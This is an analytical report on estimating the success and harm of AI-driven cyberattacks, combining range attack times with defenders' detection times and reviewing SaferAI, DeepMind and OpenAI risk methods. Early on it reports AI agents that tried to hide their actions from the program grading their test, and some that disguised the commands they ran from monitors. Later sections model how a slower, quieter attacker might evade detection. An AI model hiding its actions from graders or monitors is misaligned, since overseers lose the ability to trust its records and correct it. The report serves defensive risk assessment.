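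The four intrusions in the table are far too few to give a distribution of detection times, and only two have a usable time. The table also includes only intrusions that someone discovered and recognised as the work of an AI. Recognition was easier at Hugging Face because the agents carelessly left behind encryption keys and pages of incoherent text. Hugging Face also recovered their logs from the outside server they had used as a base. A more careful attacker might have left an intrusion that looked human, or too few traces for investigators to count its actions.

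The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that many of them aimed to disguise their actions from the program they expected to grade their test. A criminal would direct the same effort at the victim's defenders. But a criminal group might not have 700 agents running an advanced model without safeguards, and fewer agents would produce less activity for defenders to notice.

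Past detection by a model's provider is a particularly uncertain guide to future detection. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions but learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only a week after it ended. Those records may not always be reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small tests in which an agent disguised the command it was running as a different one. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

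No provider monitors an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines, so Anthropic's discovery of the espionage campaign can't be used to estimate how soon such an attacker would be caught. Hugging Face's detection time is more relevant because it came from the victim's own defences, but it is a single measurement from a company that was already using a language model to read its alerts.

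## How can attack time and detection time be combined into a chance of success?

At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to get administrative access, and the defenders probably took at least 32 hours to detect them, so the agents probably had access before they were detected. The time to objective (O), detection time (D) and response time (R) vary from one attack to the next, so a forecast for other attacks needs the probability that O < D + R.

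### A race between two times

Planners of physical security have long compared the time a thief needs with the time guards need to arrive. *Time Based Security* (Schwartau, 1999) applied the idea to computer networks. A network counts as secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and response take together, or O > D + R in the notation used here. In an example from Schwartau, robbers break into a jewellery store. Detection takes one second and they expect the police two minutes later, so they have 121 seconds if the window offers no resistance.

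These times are illustrative and don't come from recorded break-ins. An article on the method in Times Higher Education calls protection "unmeasurable" and advises defenders to rely on fast detection and reaction instead. Cyber ranges now measure O, at least for one network at a time.

Schwartau's rule gives a yes or a no because every time in it is a fixed number. When the times vary, the answer is a probability. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) sets out the race in this form. In the present notation, and provided that O is independent of D + R,

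P = *s* ∫ *f*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*, over all *t* from zero upwards.

Here *s* is the range success rate, *f*(*t*) is the distribution of attack times among the successful runs, and *S*(*t*) is the probability that D + R is longer than *t*. The integral multiplies the probability of each possible attack time by the chance that the attacker is still in the network at that point, and adds up the results. Evaluators who have a list of run times can instead calculate *S* for each successful run, count each failed run as zero, and take the average over all runs.

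The simplest useful case has a fixed attack time *T*, an instant response and a constant hazard rate *h*. In each short interval d*t*, the defenders catch a fraction *h* d*t* of the intruders they haven't yet caught, so d*S*/d*t* = −*hS*, and the solution is *S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*). The median detection time *m* is the time at which *S* equals one half, which makes *h* equal to ln 2/*m*. Therefore

P = *s* × 2^(−*T*/*m*).

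An attack that lasts as long as the median detection time has a 50% chance of staying undetected, and one that lasts twice as long has a 25% chance.

### Zero Energy with defenders added

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, so *s* is provisionally set to 100%. Its median run took 15.4 hours, which is used as *T*. If the defenders' median detection time, *m*, is 14 days (336 hours), *T*/*m* is about 0.046 and P is 97%. P falls to 64% if *m* is 24 hours and to 7% if it is 4 hours.

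| Median detection time | Fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run (5.3 hours) | Median GPT-6.2 Astra run (15.4 hours) | Median GPT-6 Astra run (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 64% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

The two models look equally good on the range, since both succeeded in every run they completed. But against defenders whose median detection time is 24 hours, the newer model is more than twice as likely to succeed as the older one. Once models stop failing on a range, the time they take is more informative than their success rate.

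Using a single typical time also ignores the effect of fast runs. In a hypothetical example, half the runs take 5.3 hours, the fastest time Constantin reports, and the other half take 25.5 hours. The average is still 15.4 hours, but against defenders with a 4-hour median, P is 21% rather than the 7% in the table, because the fast runs raise P far more than the slow runs lower it. Evaluators could avoid this error by publishing the time of every run.

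Removing the attacker also takes time. If it takes *r* hours, any detection in the last *r* hours of the attack comes too late, so *T* in the formula becomes *T* − *r*. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the agents. A similar delay would raise P from 7% to 18% for the 4-hour median and from 64% to 75% for the 24-hour median.

Slow response also limits how much faster detection can help. If attack times and detection times are both exponential, with rates *α* and *δ*, the chance that the defenders prevent the harm is

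[*δ*/(*α* + *δ*)] × e^(−*αr*).

Better detection brings the first factor closer to 1 but does not change the second. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, *α* is 0.02 per second, so an attack takes 50 seconds on average to do harm. If the response then takes a minute, even instant detection would prevent only 30% of the attacks.

### Which detection time?

All three medians in the table have some support. Mandiant's median dwell time is 14 days. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) supports the 24-hour median with a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, which found that defenders detected nearly half of incidents within a day. *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a survey by SimSpace, which sells cyber ranges, found that 41% of respondents put their mean detection time at between one and six hours, 24% put it at under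 an hour, and 21% were unsure.

So an analyst could publish 97%, 64% or 7% for the same attack by the same model and cite a source for each. Sophos' three-day median gives 86%, and IBM's mean of 183 days gives 99.6%. An analyst who mistook CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time for a detection time would get a P of almost zero.

Putting a reported dwell time straight into the formula is a mistake, because the formula requires the time these defenders would have taken to find the intruder by themselves. Many dwell times end earlier, with a ransom note or a call from an outsider. In the earlier invented set of 100 intrusions, the published median was 5 days, but the defenders found nobody until day 30. With that median, the formula gives a 15.4-hour attack a 91% chance of staying undetected, when the true figure in the example is 100%. Real statistics can also overstate the chance of staying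 undetected, because they leave out intruders whom defenders removed within minutes.

Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people can only time the attacks they noticed. SimSpace contrasts the confidence of the organisations it surveyed with measured performance, which varied by about 10 to 25 percentage points between events even within one organisation. Suppose defenders never catch a fraction *u* of attackers and catch the rest with a median of *m*. Then

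*S*(*t*) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × 2^(−*t*/*m*).

If *u* is 50% and *m* is 4 hours, a 15.4-hour attack has a 53% chance of going undetected. The organisation could truthfully report a typical detection time of four hours, but an analyst who used only that figure would calculate a 7% chance.

The best input would be the share of all intruders, including those nobody ever found, whom defenders evict within 15 hours. Red-team exercises can measure this directly. In CISA's five published exercises, only the water organisation evicted the team from its first foothold that quickly. This puts *S* at 15.4 hours at about 80%, with a 95% interval of 28% to over 99%. The interval is very wide, but the estimate doesn't require a median or an assumption about the hazard rate. It assumes that an AI agent would be as hard to notice as CISA's careful human team.

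### Counting actions instead of hours

If the hazard of detection is constant per hour, an attacker who does the same work in half the time has half the exposure. This assumption is reasonable when detection depends on the calendar, as when someone reviews the logs every week or an administrator notices a strange account on Monday morning. It is much less reasonable when software rules detect particular actions.

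Suppose each action has an independent chance *p* of leading to detection. The chance of getting through *n* actions undetected is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*,

and hours don't appear at all. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, an attacker taking that many actions would stay undetected 17% of the time. If 1 in 10,000 is only the chance of an alert, and defenders act on one alert in ten, *p* falls to 1 in 100,000 and the chance rises to 84%. Both values of *p* are invented. If the count leaves out the actions on outside servers, the two results are 28% and 88%.

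Even a very small *p* matters over thousands of actions. An intruder has an even chance of finishing 17,600 actions undetected only if *p* is about 1 in 25,000. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the US research organisation CNA, reached a similar conclusion using an abstract model of intruders and defenders that CNA checked against real data. It found that, to succeed, an intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders.

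The per-hour and per-action models are closely related. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a defender who returns after a random, exponentially distributed interval, and an attacker who has to finish *n* exploits before then. It simplifies the problem by having the attacker move at a uniform speed. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) lets the attacker's steps come at random times too, at an average rate *λ*, while the defender returns at rate *λ*_D. The chance that the attacker completes at least *n* steps first is

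[*λ*/(*λ* + *λ*_D)]^*n*.

This is the per-action formula with *p* = *λ*_D/(*λ* + *λ*_D), so the two models fit the same data equally well for an attacker who always works at the same pace. If the attacker speeds up, the chance of detection per action falls in the per-hour model, because *λ*_D stays the same, while the chance of detection per hour rises in the per-action model, because *p* stays the same.

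Nearly all the evidence on detection comes from human intruders, so this disagreement greatly affects estimates for AI agents. Suppose a person needs 100 hours and 2,000 actions to reach an objective, against defenders whose median detection time is 24 hours. The person has about a 6% chance of staying undetected. An agent that takes the same 2,000 actions in 10 hours has a 75% chance under the per-hour model, but still 6% under the per-action model. If the agent needs 20,000 actions because many of its attempts fail, its chance under the per-action model is practically zero.

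The better model for a fast agent depends on who or what reads the alerts. If software reacts to each suspicious action, or staff respond at any hour, the per-action model is better, and speed helps the agent mainly by letting it do more before the defender responds. If alerts wait for a person to review them, the per-hour model is more accurate. The agents that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested set off thousands of alerts, which would matter a great deal to a defender who responds at any hour but hardly at all to one who reviews alerts later.

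Most organisations have some of each, and if the two routes to detection are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack on 11 July, 320 actions an hour, a 15.4-hour attack would contain about 4,900 actions. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the attacker survives the alerts 61% of the time. It survives a 24-hour clock 64% of the time, and both together 39% of the time. (The pace at Hugging Face came from hundreds of agents, so a single agent would probably take fewer actions.)

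### Where earlier attack times came from

Before anyone ran AI models on ranges, researchers had to get attack times from people or from vulnerability data. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from experiments in which people tried to break into computer systems. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, had described a pilot for such experiments.

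Jonsson and Olovsson divided an attacker's work into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative phase, and expected most successful attacks to happen in the standard phase. The times between breaches in that phase followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long the attackers had already been trying, as with the failure of a component that doesn't wear out. They concluded that engineers' methods for predicting failures might also work for security.

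Jonsson and Olovsson's constant rate is the rate at which attackers succeed, so it can't justify a constant hazard of detection. It also applies to single breaches, whereas a complete attack needs several in a row, and the sum of several random times varies proportionally less than each one. The Zero Energy times fit this. If they were exponential with a median of 15.4 hours, there would be only about a 6% chance that none of 12 runs finished in under 5.3 hours. On that range, the Astra models also did original research, which resembles Jonsson and Olovsson's innovative phase, where they expected people to succeed only rarely.

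McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, tried to calculate attack times without running an attack. The paper, which appeared in a book in 2006, covers the time an attacker needs to gain access to one component. The attacker may already have a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), may have to find or write one for a known flaw, or may have to wait for a new flaw. With *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ as the average times for these cases, the expected time is

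*a* *t*₁ + (1 − *a*)[(1 − *b*) *t*₂ + *b* *t*₃],

where *a* is the chance that the attacker already has an exploit and *b* is the chance that the attacker can't exploit any of the known flaws.

The model's inputs are a mixture of data and guesses. McQueen and colleagues took the number of known flaws, 9,447, from a public database. They assumed that a novice had 50 ready exploits, because a website offered 50 that were trivial to use, and that the number grew with skill to 450 for an expert. They based the share of flaws each type of attacker could exploit on one expert's judgement of 20 flaws. Writing an exploit takes 5.8 days in the model, the average time from the announcement of a flaw to the release of code for it. For an attacker who already has an exploit, they set the time needed at one working day, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because two amateurs in Jonsson's experiments had needed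 about four hours for a breach.

The model was applied to a small industrial control system before and after security improvements. The improvements cut the number of serious flaws by 86% overall, but only from 19 to 11 on the most exposed component. With 19 flaws, an expert has a ready exploit 60% of the time, so the expected attack time is 0.6 × 1 day + 0.4 × 5.8 days, or about 2.9 days. With 11 flaws, it rises to 3.8 days.

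The effect of those extra 22 hours depends on how quickly the defenders detect attacks. If the estimates are treated as calendar time during which the defenders could notice the attack, the improvements cut the attacker's chance of success from 13% to 7% at a company with a 24-hour median detection time. At a company with a 14-day median, they cut it from 87% to 83%, because an attacker there usually has enough time to finish either way.

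McQueen and colleagues state that they had not validated their estimates. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later tried to fix mathematical flaws in the method. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* extends the method from single components to whole networks by dividing them into zones and modelling the attacker's path between zones. Both papers still estimate only O. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* comes closer to P because it models an attack as phases that each take time, and the system may detect and interrupt the attacker at any phase.

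Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the exponential assumption using every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Distributions with longer tails fitted better, with a log-normal distribution describing the times between intrusions and a Pareto distribution describing the time to a computer's first intrusion. Some computers went much longer without a detected intrusion than an exponential distribution would predict.

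Holm's times include the wait for an attacker to arrive, so they can't be used as O. But we would expect long tails like these from a population that mixes easy and hard targets, even if each target has a constant hazard. Detection times have the same problem.

### How the assumptions fail

Detection rates probably differ enormously between organisations. Suppose 40% of organisations have a median detection time of one hour and the other 60% have a median of 53 days. The overall median is 14 days, and the simple formula gives a 15.4-hour attack a 97% chance of success. The true chance is 60%, because the quick organisations catch almost all intruders within hours. For attacks that last longer than the overall median, the formula gives too low a chance. In both cases, the mix of quick and slow defenders makes the true chance closer to 50% than the formula's estimate.

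The hazard also changes with the time of day. At a hypothetical company, staff watch for intrusions only from 8am to 6pm on weekdays, and the median detection time is four working hours. An attack that starts at 8am on Monday and lasts 15.4 hours has an 18% chance of staying undetected. If the same attack starts at 6pm on Friday, the chance is 100%, because nobody is watching for the next 62 hours.

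O and D are also unlikely to be independent, since a company that configures its network carefully probably also watches it carefully. Assuming independence may have only a small effect on the average P. Suppose an agent needs 40 hours at half of companies, where the median detection time is 4 hours, and 10 hours at the other half, where the median is 14 days. The average P is 49%, and treating O and D as independent would give 52%. But the average is of little use to either group, because P is 0.1% at the careful companies and 98% at the others.

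Defenders can also slow an attack without removing the attacker. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended the enterprise range, the attack took about 12 hours instead of about 4. If the hazard of detection were constant and the median detection time were 24 hours, that delay would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 89% to 70%.

#### Attackers who slow down

An attacker who expects to be watched may trade speed for quiet. Suppose an attack that takes 15 hours has a 37% chance of avoiding detection through alerts, and that spreading it over 60 hours raises this to 78%. The longer attack also gives the defenders' other checks more time to find it:

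| Median detection time by other means | 15-hour attack | 60-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 36% | 69% |
| 24 hours | 24% | 14% |

Working slowly to stay quiet nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success against the slow defenders but almost halves it against the fast ones. An attack time measured on a range that doesn't penalize noise may therefore be much shorter than the time a sensible attacker would choose. It isn't clear that current models could benefit from slowing down, given the flat evasion scores Irregular reported.

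#### Defenders who use AI

AI can shorten D by reading every alert, and R by acting without waiting for a person. Hugging Face already used a language model on its alerts, and detection there took 32 to 46 hours. If that were typical, a 15.4-hour attack would stay undetected 72% to 79% of the time. On the military range, Opus 4.6 shut out the attacker within an hour. By the formula, a 15.4-hour attack would have essentially no chance against defenders who were always that fast.

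But on the enterprise range, the same model detected an attacker and never managed to remove it. R is then infinite in the formula, so quick detection doesn't reduce P. If defenders can remove only half of the attackers they detect, P can't fall below half of the range success rate, however small D becomes. Detection times from 2025 may also be too long for an attack in 2027, because most defenders in 2025 had weaker AI tools than those available now.

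#### Goals short of full control

The 15.4 hours is the time needed to gain administrative control of Zero Energy's research section. Many attackers want something that takes less time. In the case Sysdig observed in May 2026, an agent copied an internal database in under an hour. A one-hour attack stays undetected 84% of the time against defenders with a median detection time of 4 hours, and 97% of the time against defenders with a median of 24 hours. For the 15.4-hour attack, the figures are 7% and 64%. A company with good detection could therefore be fairly safe from a takeover of its network and still lose its customer records. P has to be calculated separately for each type of loss, using the time an attacker needs to cause it.

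### Bounds on the answer

A median detection time gives only one point on the curve *S*(*t*), the time at which half of the intruders remain undetected. The curve can't rise, so an attack shorter than the median has at least a 50% chance of going undetected, and a longer one has at most a 50% chance. A more precise estimate requires assumptions about the hazard.

The first three rows of the table apply this to a 15.4-hour attack from a foothold on a network like Zero Energy. The lower ends of their estimates use a success rate of only 78% on the cyber range, the lower bound from 12 successes in 12 runs. The medians must be true detection times that include intruders who are never found, so Mandiant's 14-day median can't be used in the first row. The constant-hazard estimates assume an instant response. The 50% limit in the third row holds as long as the response takes less than 11.4 hours.

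The last two rows cover an attack of 17,600 actions by an agent that would certainly succeed if nobody stopped it. If the chance *p* of detecting each action is 1 in 100,000, these chances add up to 17.6%. The chance of at least one detection can't exceed that sum, so the attacker succeeds at least 82% of the time, even if detections of different actions are correlated. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the sum is above 100% and puts no useful limit on the chance of detection.

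| What is known about detection | Same constant hazard everywhere | Constant hazard that differs between organisations | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days | 76% to 97% | 39% to 97% | 39% to 100% |
| Median of 24 hours | 50% to 64% | 39% to 64% | 39% to 100% |
| Median of 4 hours | 5% to 7% | 5% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
| Average of 1 in 10,000 per action | 17% | 17% to nearly 100% | 0% to nearly 100% |
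| Average of 1 in 100,000 per action | 84% | 84% to nearly 100% | 82% to nearly 100% |

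## How do risk models get from a chance of success to expected harm?

The chance of success, P, is one of four numbers that determine how much damage attackers do. If N groups each make A attempts a year, and each success costs the victim L on average, the expected harm per year is

H = N × A × P × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $15 million a year. AI could raise any of the four factors:

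| Change | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $15 million |
| 150 groups instead of 100 | $22.5 million |
| 30 attempts per group instead of 10 | $45 million |
| 5% of attempts succeed instead of 3% | $25 million |
| Each success costs $700,000 instead of $500,000 | $21 million |
| All four changes | $157.5 million |

The increases multiply, so together they raise the harm more than tenfold. More attempts can also outweigh a lower success rate. If the groups hand the work to careless agents that make 30 attempts but succeed only 2% of the time, the harm doubles to $30 million.

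An expected value also doesn't show how losses are distributed. A hundred $1 million thefts every year and a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $100 million a year, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

### Filling in the chain

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, built nine risk models of this form, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In the one they published in full, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The group steals data, encrypts the firm's systems and demands a ransom.

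The team began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. To estimate the number of groups, it started from about 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from a larger gang. It assumed that 200 of them are groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attack firms like this one. It then assumed that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

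The estimated number of attempts is just as rough. An average attempt takes four or five person-days, which would let a group make about 150 a year. Two other calculations gave 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200.

The team estimated the chance of success by splitting the attack into nine steps and estimating the chance that each would work if the previous ones had. The estimates are 60% for initial access, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 85% for exploring the network, 65% for moving through it, 90% for collecting data, 90% for keeping a channel open to the outside, 85% for getting the data out and 80% for encrypting the systems. Multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds.

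The average loss is $815,000. Most of it is the $650,000 cost of recovery, which the victim bears whether or not it pays. The other $165,000 assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The expected harm is then 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $815,000, or about $104 million a year. (Murray and colleagues round the loss down and get $102 million.)

These inputs imply about 13 successes per group each year, which is hard to check even against known cases. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate each year. The team treats an affiliate as one person in one calculation, which would mean about 35 successes a year for a group of ten, but elsewhere defines an affiliate as the whole group, which would mean about three. The figure of 13 lies between these two results, which differ about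 tenfold because of the definition alone.

The risk model has no separate step for avoiding detection, because the team assumes that the chance of success at each step already accounts for it. The model also leaves out time, so it can't be used to estimate what an attacker gains by working faster. A range result can still replace the estimates for the steps between the foothold and control of the network. If we use the 64% chance calculated earlier for a 15.4-hour attack and a 24-hour median detection time, and keep the other estimates unchanged, the expected harm rises from $104 million to about $380 million. This assumes that all the groups can get a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, that small firms are as hard to attack as Zero Energy, and that those firms detect intruders within a day half the time.

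### How a benchmark score moves the estimates

No data set links benchmark scores to successful ransomware attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, describes it as desirable to map AI capabilities directly to risk, but relies on expert judgement instead, as the nuclear industry does for some risks.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried this on one step of an attack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys working malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. Security experts then estimated how likely the group was to succeed if the hardest task its AI model could solve were each of five Cybench tasks in turn. The fastest human teams had taken between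 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks.

The experts answered alone, discussed their answers and then answered again. The discussion sometimes changed their estimates a lot. One expert, for example, lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. In the end they put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

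The second range is wide largely because the experts had split into two discussion groups, which reached different conclusions. For a task that took the fastest humans about four hours, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought a model able to solve such puzzles would give criminals skills that many of them lack. The second thought real malware development is much messier than a puzzle, and that few people know how to use an AI model well for it. Only five people gave estimates for this task, and they had heard their own group's arguments, so their estimates are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

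More puzzles would not settle that disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as comparing how well people do it with and without AI. The experts in the pilot also asked what defences the company had and how long the attackers could take. D and O represent these factors, which a puzzle score does not measure.

#### The full ransomware study

For the published ransomware case, nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed the results and then estimated again.

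Their arguments show that much of the chain depends on things hacking benchmarks don't measure. Some thought AI would bring in few new groups, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others doubted that groups would want to make many more attacks, since that would attract more attention. Some expected that gaining higher privileges faster would reduce the risk of detection, while others thought speed mattered less against automated defences. This is the same disagreement as whether to model detection as a hazard per hour or per action.

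For the other eight cases, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists. They compared it with the human experts on the ransomware case. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a larger rise in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, most of the published results may be too low.

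To use any of these estimates, the team also had to place real AI models on the difficulty scale. One of its two benchmarks was BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best AI system with published results had found five of the flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. The system had actually found only two of the 14 easiest, and three much harder ones. Difficulty labels also predict AI performance poorly in Irregular's tests.

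Some factors have no suitable benchmark. The team tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench, mainly because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledges that ransom sizes probably have little to do with either benchmark.

### From estimates to a total

The team combines the experts' ranges into one distribution of harm using a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values.

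Taking all the values from the same expert matters because someone who expects many attacks may also expect large losses. Suppose one expert predicts 10 successes a year at $1 million each, and another predicts 100 at $5 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $500 million, which average $255 million. Averaging each factor first would give 55 successes at $3 million each, or $165 million.

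The table multiplies the most likely value of each factor for the ransomware case. The two columns with AI use the simulated experts' estimates.

| Factor | Little or no AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
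| Product | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

The simulation shows how uncertain these products are. For the best AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated totals lie between $9 million and $1.7 billion, and the most likely total is $103 million. The expected harm is the mean, which is far higher than the most likely total because the distribution has a long tail of very high totals. The closeness of the $103 million to the $104 million baseline therefore doesn't mean that AI adds no harm.

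The team also calculated how much each factor contributes to the rise. Because the factors multiply, it compared the logarithms of their increases. By this measure, 46% of the rise between the first and last columns of the table comes from the chance of success, 33% from the number of groups, 13% from the number of attempts and 9% from the loss per success. Across all nine cases, no factor was consistently the largest contributor, and the number of attempts was never the largest.

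The finding about attempts may already be out of date. The simulated experts predicted that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attacks, and the baseline assumes several days of human work per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 2,000 runs a year would cost a group about $336,000, compared with the $2.1 million in ransoms that the baseline implies for each group. Ten times as many attempts at the same success rate would raise the expected harm from $104 million to about $1 billion. The group would still have to choose victims and negotiate ransoms, but an agent could do some of that work.

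In seven of the nine cases, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. It lowered the harm for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team uses a distribution whose mean is

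(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6,

where *a* and *b* are its lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely one. A baseline with a low of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high of 100 has a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert then gives 5, 12 and 20, the most likely value rises but the mean falls to about 12. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges like this, so a fall in expected harm doesn't necessarily mean that they thought AI would hinder the attackers.

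Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Comparisons between cases and between factors are more useful, though the narrow ranges distort some of these too.

### Which costs does AI remove?

Google DeepMind's approach starts with the resources an attacker needs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the resources needed for stages of an attack that used to take rare skills or months of work. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose to track seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws.

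To find which stages of an attack take the most resources, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI, plus any other expenses. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

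| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack code | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Pursuing the final goal | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting the flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Keeping a channel to the outside | 6% | 3 |
| Installing malware | 3% | 2 |

These shares limit how much AI can reduce the cost of an attack. Making installation free would cut the total by only 3%. Making both code preparation and reconnaissance 90% cheaper would cut it by about half, so an attacker with the same budget could make about twice as many attempts, doubling A in the harm formula.

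Without guessing the number of criminals in the world, defenders can use the framework to see where AI is likely to change attackers' behaviour. But an attacker can still be caught at a stage that costs little. An intruder might install malware in ten minutes and set off the alert that ends the attack, so the cost shares can't replace estimates of P.

The 13 attacks are also a poor sample of ordinary crime, because the researchers chose them for their exceptional impact. A gang that rents its ransomware spends much less on preparing code than the creators of Stuxnet did. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a score for how much an AI model cuts the cost of attacks, but their published test results give the number of challenges a model solved out of 50 and a chart of where savings seem likely, without estimating the savings in money.

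### Thresholds that need no estimate of harm

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company decides in advance that a certain ability will trigger certain safeguards, then tests whether a model has the ability.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and write working attacks for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

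On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. This doubt alone led OpenAI to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolate its test environments and monitor all use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a hardened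 browser and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't include the number of likely attackers, the chance that defenders would catch them, or the losses. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but didn't state a probability of harm before or after applying them.

The threshold also depends on how people interpret its wording. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts had watched it defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both findings may be correct, but then the designation depends on which systems count as hardened and how many count as "many".

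The best argument for thresholds is speed. OpenAI acted on test results from the previous few days, while a study like SaferAI's takes experts weeks or months. A threshold also works when the estimate of harm is too imprecise to use. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year for the ransomware case, it could not tell from a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion whether an AI model was over the limit.

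Murray and colleagues object that a threshold can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. A quantitative model at least lets us compare safeguards. In the ransomware case, late-2025 AI raises the product in the table from $104 million to $258 million. Groups without the AI model would still attack, so keeping it from a quarter of all groups would remove only about a quarter of the $154 million increase, or 15% of the total. Halving every group's chance of success would remove 50%. These percentages stay the same if both totals are wrong by the same factor. Thresholds are therefore better for deciding quickly whether to hold a model back, and risk models for choosing what to do next.

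### Who can make the attempts?

SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI model. With a closed model, which users reach only through its developer, attackers' access depends on the safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past these safeguards.

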